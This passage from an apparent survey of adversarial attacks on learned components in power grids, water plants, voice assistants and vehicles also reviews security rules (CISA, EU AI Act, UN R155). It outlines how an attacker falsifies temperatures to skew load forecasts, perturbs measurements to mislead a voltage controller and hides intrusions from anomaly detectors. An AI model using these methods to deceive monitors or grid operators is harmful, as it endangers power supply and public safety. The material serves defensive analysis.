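All these attacks happen after training. But if an intruder is already active while the plant records training data, the detector may learn to treat the intrusion as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors under such contamination, using data from SWaT, a water treatment test plant.

### An intruder who is already inside

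The intruder in the water studies has already entered the plant's network and can send commands to its pumps and valves, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a road sign never enters the car's computer. The intruder could do damage even in a plant with no learned components. Fooling the detector gives the intruder more time before anyone responds, which matters most for slow damage such as wrong chemical dosing or wear on a pump.

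Forging sensor readings to hide an attack is also older than learned detectors. Erba and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack, in which malware sabotaged uranium centrifuges and sent false sensor readings to conceal the damage. However, Stuxnet is not a recorded case of an attacker evading a learned detector.

An attacker must break into the network before deceiving the detector, so ordinary network security protects the detector better than a vehicle's computer security protects its traffic sign recogniser. Many industrial protocols have neither encryption nor authentication, so an intruder on the network can change readings in transit. Authenticating the readings would prevent this, but Erba and colleagues note that it would add costs to normal operation. It also can't help if the intruder controls the computer that runs the detector.

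### From a false temperature to a power shortage

Electricity demand forecasts use data from outside the grid operator's network. Demand depends strongly on the weather, and operators often get temperature forecasts from an online service. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) studies an attacker who changes only those temperatures. The attacker has to compromise the weather service or its connection to the operator, but doesn't need to break into the grid's control system.

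Let f(T) be the demand forecast for temperatures T. The attacker looks for false temperatures T′ that minimise

γ × f(T′), where no temperature changes by more than ε.

Setting γ to 1 lowers the forecast, and setting it to −1 raises it. An attacker without the model's weights can train a substitute on historical data and use it to carry out a transfer attack. An attacker who can query the real model can instead raise and lower each temperature slightly, measure the effect on the forecast, and then move all the temperatures in the harmful direction.

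Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network to forecast electricity demand, using Swiss demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. The average error was 1.5% to 1.7% with correct temperatures. When the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C), the error rose to between 9% and 13%. The transfer attack was designed on a substitute model trained on the same data as the real one, which probably made it more successful.

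Many power stations need hours to start, so the grid operator uses a demand forecast to decide a day ahead which generators will run, a step called unit commitment. On the day, economic dispatch divides the actual demand among the running generators as cheaply as possible. If the forecast is too high, the operator wastes money starting generators that aren't needed. A forecast that is too low may leave the running generators unable to meet demand, forcing the operator to cut off some customers (load shedding).

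Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's peak is 8,000 MW and the operator adds a 3% reserve, as in the simulation. If the generators match the requirement exactly, 8,240 MW is available. An ordinary forecast error of 1.6% is about 130 MW, which the reserve covers. If an attacker has hidden 1,000 MW of demand from the forecast, the real peak is 9,000 MW and the grid is 760 MW short. The shortage could be smaller, because generators come in large units and their combined capacity may exceed the requirement.

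In a simulated grid with seven generators, false low forecasts caused load shedding on 19 of 70 days with the transfer attack and 22 with the query attack. The generators couldn't change their output as fast as demand changed on 63 days with the transfer attack and 60 with the query attack. The paper gives no matching count for correct forecasts, so some of these ramping failures may have happened without an attack. False high forecasts were less harmful, but on some days they added roughly $290,000 to $360,000 in operating costs, as much as four or five hours of normal operation.

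The simulation is level 1 evidence and leaves out much of what a real operator could do, such as importing power, updating the forecast during the day and starting emergency generators within minutes. It does show convincingly that a forecast can be very accurate on ordinary data and still go badly wrong when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. A sensible first defence would be to compare temperatures from several independent weather services, since the attacker would then have to falsify more than one. Another is to retrain the model. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) computes the optimal attack on one class of neural network within a fixed attack budget and proposes adversarial training against it.

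### Learned voltage control

People can check a forecast during planning, before it affects the generators, but a learned controller leaves less time for checking. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) studies a controller that keeps the voltage within limits in a simulated distribution network with 20 solar installations. The controller learned by trial and error to estimate the future reward from each possible action. The attacker slightly changes the voltage measurements the controller receives, which distorts these estimates and leads it to choose worse actions.

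The study compares the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues with one that takes several smaller steps. The one-step attack lowered the controller's average reward more, but the multi-step attack caused substantially more voltage violations. Engineers who judged the attacks by reward alone would therefore underestimate the multi-step attack. As a defence, the study trains two further controllers on attacked measurements, one for each attack. All of this is level 1.

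In this case, the learned component can make an intrusion worse instead of hiding it. An intruder who can change measurements but can't command the equipment may get the controller to issue a harmful command. But conventional controllers also act on false measurements, so measuring how much of the risk comes from learning would require testing the study's attacks on a conventional controller too.

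### Guidance for plant operators

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In this voluntary guidance, the agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

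CISA's most specific advice is that operators should limit AI that actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant switches back. For the voltage controller, this rule could switch control to a conventional regulator when the voltage leaves a safe range, as long as the check uses measurements the intruder hasn't changed. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly" shouldn't make safety decisions in these systems.

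CISA also recommends that plants push data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the control network. This would keep someone who takes over an outside AI service from using the connection to reach the pumps, but it wouldn't stop the concealment attacks on water systems, because their false readings travel in the permitted direction, from the plant to the detector.

The advice on staff training fits those attacks better. Operators should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, or what they can see and hear. In the pump example, a mechanical gauge on the pipe would still show the high pressure, but operators have no particular reason to look at it when the detector raises no alarm.

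Frequent false alarms make that check less likely. CISA asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events they expect. The WADI detector raised two ten-minute false alarms during seven hours of normal operation. At that rate, staff would deal with about seven a day, or 2,500 a year, in a plant that might never be attacked.

The guidance tells operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and to test their AI systems against attacks. It also advises them to ask suppliers which products contain AI, where the models run and whether the operator can switch them off. Those questions matter because the studies described here tested attacks only on research detectors, forecasts and controllers, not on commercial ones.

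## Recorded use outside research, and the rules makers must meet

Researchers carried out all the attacks on learned components described so far. A television advertisement from 2017 and the tyres laid on Russian bombers come closer to level 4 (recorded hostile use), but neither clearly reaches it.

### Crimes, exercises and accidents in the databases

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. MITRE cites a case in which an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system led to losses of over $77 million. This was a hostile attack on a learned component, but no physical system was involved.

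ATLAS also contains demonstrations. In one case, MITRE's red team (specialists who attack a system to test it) physically evaded a commercial face identification service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces the case, which is labelled an exercise. It is level 3 evidence, so an entry in ATLAS doesn't by itself prove that a crime took place. Cunningham (2026) reports that ATLAS has added case studies and a filter for technique maturity, which should make such differences easier to find.

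The AI Incident Database, another public collection, covers harm and near misses involving AI, whatever the cause. It would include a car whose detector fails in heavy rain as well as one that somebody attacked, so the number of entries about cars or robots does not measure how often people attack them.

### An advertisement that spoke to the speakers

On 12 April 2017, *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) described a commercial in which an actor looks into the camera and asks Google what the Whopper burger is. Phones and smart speakers around the country responded by listing the ingredients, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. The newspaper said it was probably the first advertisement to trigger such devices on purpose.

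Burger King intended its advertisement to trigger Google Home devices. Its president called the technology a way to "punch through that fourth wall", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* (2017). Burger King also said it had not worked with Google on the advertisement, according to NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*.

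Like the ultrasound and laser attacks, the advertisement exploited the device's failure to check who was speaking. Burger King didn't need to hide the command or know anything about the speech recogniser. A single broadcast reached far more homes than a laser could. A different command might have operated connected devices, since the garage door opener in the *Light Commands* study required no authentication.

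But Burger King's advertisement only made the devices talk, and the company wanted publicity. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, called it outrageous but not illegal. The advertisement is best classed as recorded unauthorised use, just short of level 4.

Google blocked the advertisement in less than three hours. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reported that Google Home still answered when a real person asked the same question, so Google had apparently registered the sound clip, as it does with its own commercials. Registering a clip quickly blocks a recording that Google already knows about, but a new recording of the same sentence would presumably have activated the device until Google registered it too.

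Pranksters joined in by editing the Wikipedia article that the speakers read from. International Business Times UK reported that they added cyanide and a "medium-sized child" to the burger's listed ingredients. Like indirect prompt injection, the edits changed material that an assistant fetches from outside. But they contained false ingredients rather than instructions, so they could change only what the speakers read aloud.

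Similar events had already happened by accident. According to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list*, several Echo speakers started orders when a news anchor told the story of a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa. TechRadar (2017) recalled that one of Google's own commercials had set off Google Home speakers. In each case, a wake word came from a television and a speaker responded. The accidents differed from the advertisement only in the broadcasters' intent, which a recording made by the speaker would not reveal.

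### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reproduces the image and argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that find their target by its appearance. Ukraine had begun to receive missiles with infrared imaging seekers around that time. Others suggested the tyres gave some physical protection against drones.

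According to the headline, the US military has confirmed the first explanation. That claim rests on remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a think tank event on 13 September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore gave a "classic unclassified example" in which tyres on top of an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft. In that passage she didn't name Russia, explain why anyone had used tyres or describe a test. Her remark is good evidence that an informed official believed tyres could fool such models, but weak evidence of what Russian commanders intended.

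It is also unclear whether the tyres were aimed at a learned component. Moore described image-search models that users can retrain. A missile's seeker may instead compare its camera image with a stored one and calculate how well they match, which requires no training. An earlier War Zone article, *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, mentions this kind of image matching and describes the tyres' effectiveness as unknown. Neither article reports that the tyres caused a missile to miss.

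Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. In the terms used for road signs, the tyres would be a hiding attack and the silhouettes an appearing attack. Both are close to ordinary camouflage and decoys, which armies used long before machine learning. The tyres were a deliberate wartime measure, but for now their purpose is only probable and their effect is unknown. They would reach level 4 if there were evidence that Russia meant to fool a learned model.

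Moore's main point was that the speed of retraining matters. If soldiers can label new images themselves and retrain a model at once, the model may soon recognise aircraft covered in tyres. But if retraining takes six months, the other side can switch to a different covering the next day.

### Why there may be few recorded cases

One reason is that simpler methods often work. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove it, which also affects cars without sign recognition. Similarly, a burglar can break a window instead of studying the assistant that opens it.

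Most attackers would also gain little. The tax fraud brought in a great deal of money, but making a car fail to detect a pedestrian would earn a criminal nothing by itself. Someone might do it for extortion or murder, but there are easier ways to commit both. Armed forces have a strong motive because tyres cost far less than a bomber, so it makes sense that one of the best candidates comes from a war.

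The third possible reason is that investigators fail to recognise attacks. If they recognise each attack with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that N attacks leave no record at all is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If each attack has a 1% chance of being recorded, 300 attacks would leave no record about 5% of the time. If that chance is 50%, five attacks would leave no record about 3% of the time. A lack of reports is therefore reassuring only if investigators would probably have noticed an attack.

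The lack of a motive seems the most convincing explanation for cars, but failure to recognize attacks may matter more in homes. A resident who finds the heating on will probably blame a misheard command or someone else in the household, and nobody will investigate.

### What a log would have to contain

If a car brakes hard on an empty road and its log contains only "obstacle detected at 12 metres", the cause could be a laser, a printed pattern, a reflection or an ordinary mistake by the detector. To tell these apart, investigators need the model's input data: camera images, lidar points and preferably the strength and timing of the lidar echoes.

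They also need the exact version of the model to rerun on the recorded data. If the false obstacle reappears, they can cover a suspicious pattern in the image and check whether the obstacle disappears. They can then replace the pattern with a random one of the same size. If the random pattern doesn't produce the obstacle, somebody may well have designed the original to fool a model. To prove it, they would still want the printed pattern itself or a witness.

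Storage limits how much camera data a car can keep. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, so a camera recording 20 images a second produces about 124 megabytes a second, or nearly 450 gigabytes an hour. Compression greatly reduces this but may remove the fine detail of an adversarial pattern. A practical compromise is to overwrite the data continuously and save the last 30 seconds when something unusual happens, which takes about 3.7 gigabytes per camera without compression.

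Such a recorder would save data when a false obstacle makes the car brake. It could easily miss a hiding attack, because nothing triggers it if a sticker hides a speed limit sign from the car and the driver doesn't notice. Comparing the signs that many cars detect at the same place could reveal the problem, since later cars would repeatedly fail to report a sign that earlier cars had detected.

Other systems need different records. A voice assistant would have to keep the original sound from each microphone, because a transcript of "open the garage" is the same whether the command came from the owner, a television or an ultrasonic loudspeaker. An assistant built on a language model would have to keep the calendar entries and messages it had read, along with every device command. A water plant needs a copy of its sensor readings from a source an intruder can't alter. Recordings from inside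 homes would raise privacy problems, so it would be sensible to store them on the device and delete them soon.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names these attacks more explicitly than the other binding rules discussed here. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components.

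This requires resilience as well as a management process, but it doesn't prescribe a particular physical test, such as showing a detector printed patches from set distances. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and a provider of a camera system could reasonably conclude that this testing includes printed patterns. Technical standards could make the duty more precise, but they are late.

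The European Union gave that delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

Many of the systems attacked in research may never count as high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the dates, also narrowed the term "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance don't qualify. An assistant that opens windows on request would probably fall outside Article 15, although some of the best physical evidence is for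 attacks on voice assistants. The classification of a learned detector in a waterworks may depend on whether the supplier offers it as a safety measure or as a way to improve efficiency.

Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to products covered by a group of laws that includes vehicle type approval, the procedure that lets a model go on sale. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The postponed dates therefore don't set a deadline for carmakers to show that their sign recognition resists stickers. The European Union has added an article that lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in these products, to check whether they meet requirements that include Article 15. The article doesn't oblige any carmaker to take part.

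### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers must meet the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) in countries that have adopted it. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and then approval for each type of vehicle, based on an exhaustive risk assessment.

The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the regulation as audit based. The regulation does emphasize audits, but it also requires tests. The manufacturer must test its security measures before approval, and the authority must run sample tests on a vehicle of the type, focusing on the highest risks.

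The authority's test checks the measures that the manufacturer has documented. If the manufacturer identifies laser spoofing as a high risk and describes a defence, the authority can test that defence, but it probably has nothing to test if the risk assessment doesn't mention lasers. The authority can refuse approval when an assessment leaves out a threat on the regulation's list, but that list doesn't mention adversarial examples, poisoned training data or learned components.

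The entries in the UNECE regulation closest to these attacks are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. For sensor interference, it lists security controls on systems with remote access, which would not stop an attack that uses a laser or a poster. If the listed measure doesn't fit the risk, the manufacturer must find another. The regulation also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, but in an entry about falsified driving records.

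The regulation applies less clearly to a sticker on a road sign than to a laser. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker touches neither the car nor its signals. A manufacturer could argue that the sticker is therefore a matter of road safety rather than cybersecurity. An authority could reply that it still targets the camera system. An amendment in force since January 2024 improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), but the spoofing entries in the current text concern messages, such as satellite navigation signals.

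The regulation could still improve the record of attacks. Manufacturers must be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks from vehicle data, and must report new ones to the authority at least once a year. However, UNECE doesn't specify which sensor data a car must store, and nobody is required to publish the reports.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with learned components much more directly. It is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and covers requirements, training data, testing and monitoring in use. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by errors and shortcomings in the AI. Missing a stop sign is such a shortcoming, whether the cause is snow or a sticker, so a manufacturer could include altered signs in its tests. But the specification creates no legal duty to test against attackers. Deliberate attacks are mainly covered by ISO/SAE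 21434, the car cybersecurity standard on which the calendar attack's risk ratings are based, and that standard mostly describes a process. UNECE cites ISO/SAE 21434 as an example of what an authority's staff should know, and does not mention ISO/PAS 8800.

### Machines and robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers machines including industrial robots, applies from January 2027. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also have limits that keep them within their defined task and space. They must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but this need not include the camera images that would reveal an attack using a printed patch.

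These requirements apply to the machine itself, so a management process alone doesn't satisfy them. For certain learned safety components, an independent body must also check compliance. But the regulation doesn't specify a test with adversarial patterns.

The main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add these more specific rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028, and they must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Until then, the maker of a robot arm has to decide whether a patterned sheet of paper beside the arm is a "reasonably foreseeable" attack. The maker could argue that it isn't in a fenced factory, but that would be harder to defend for a robot that works among visitors.
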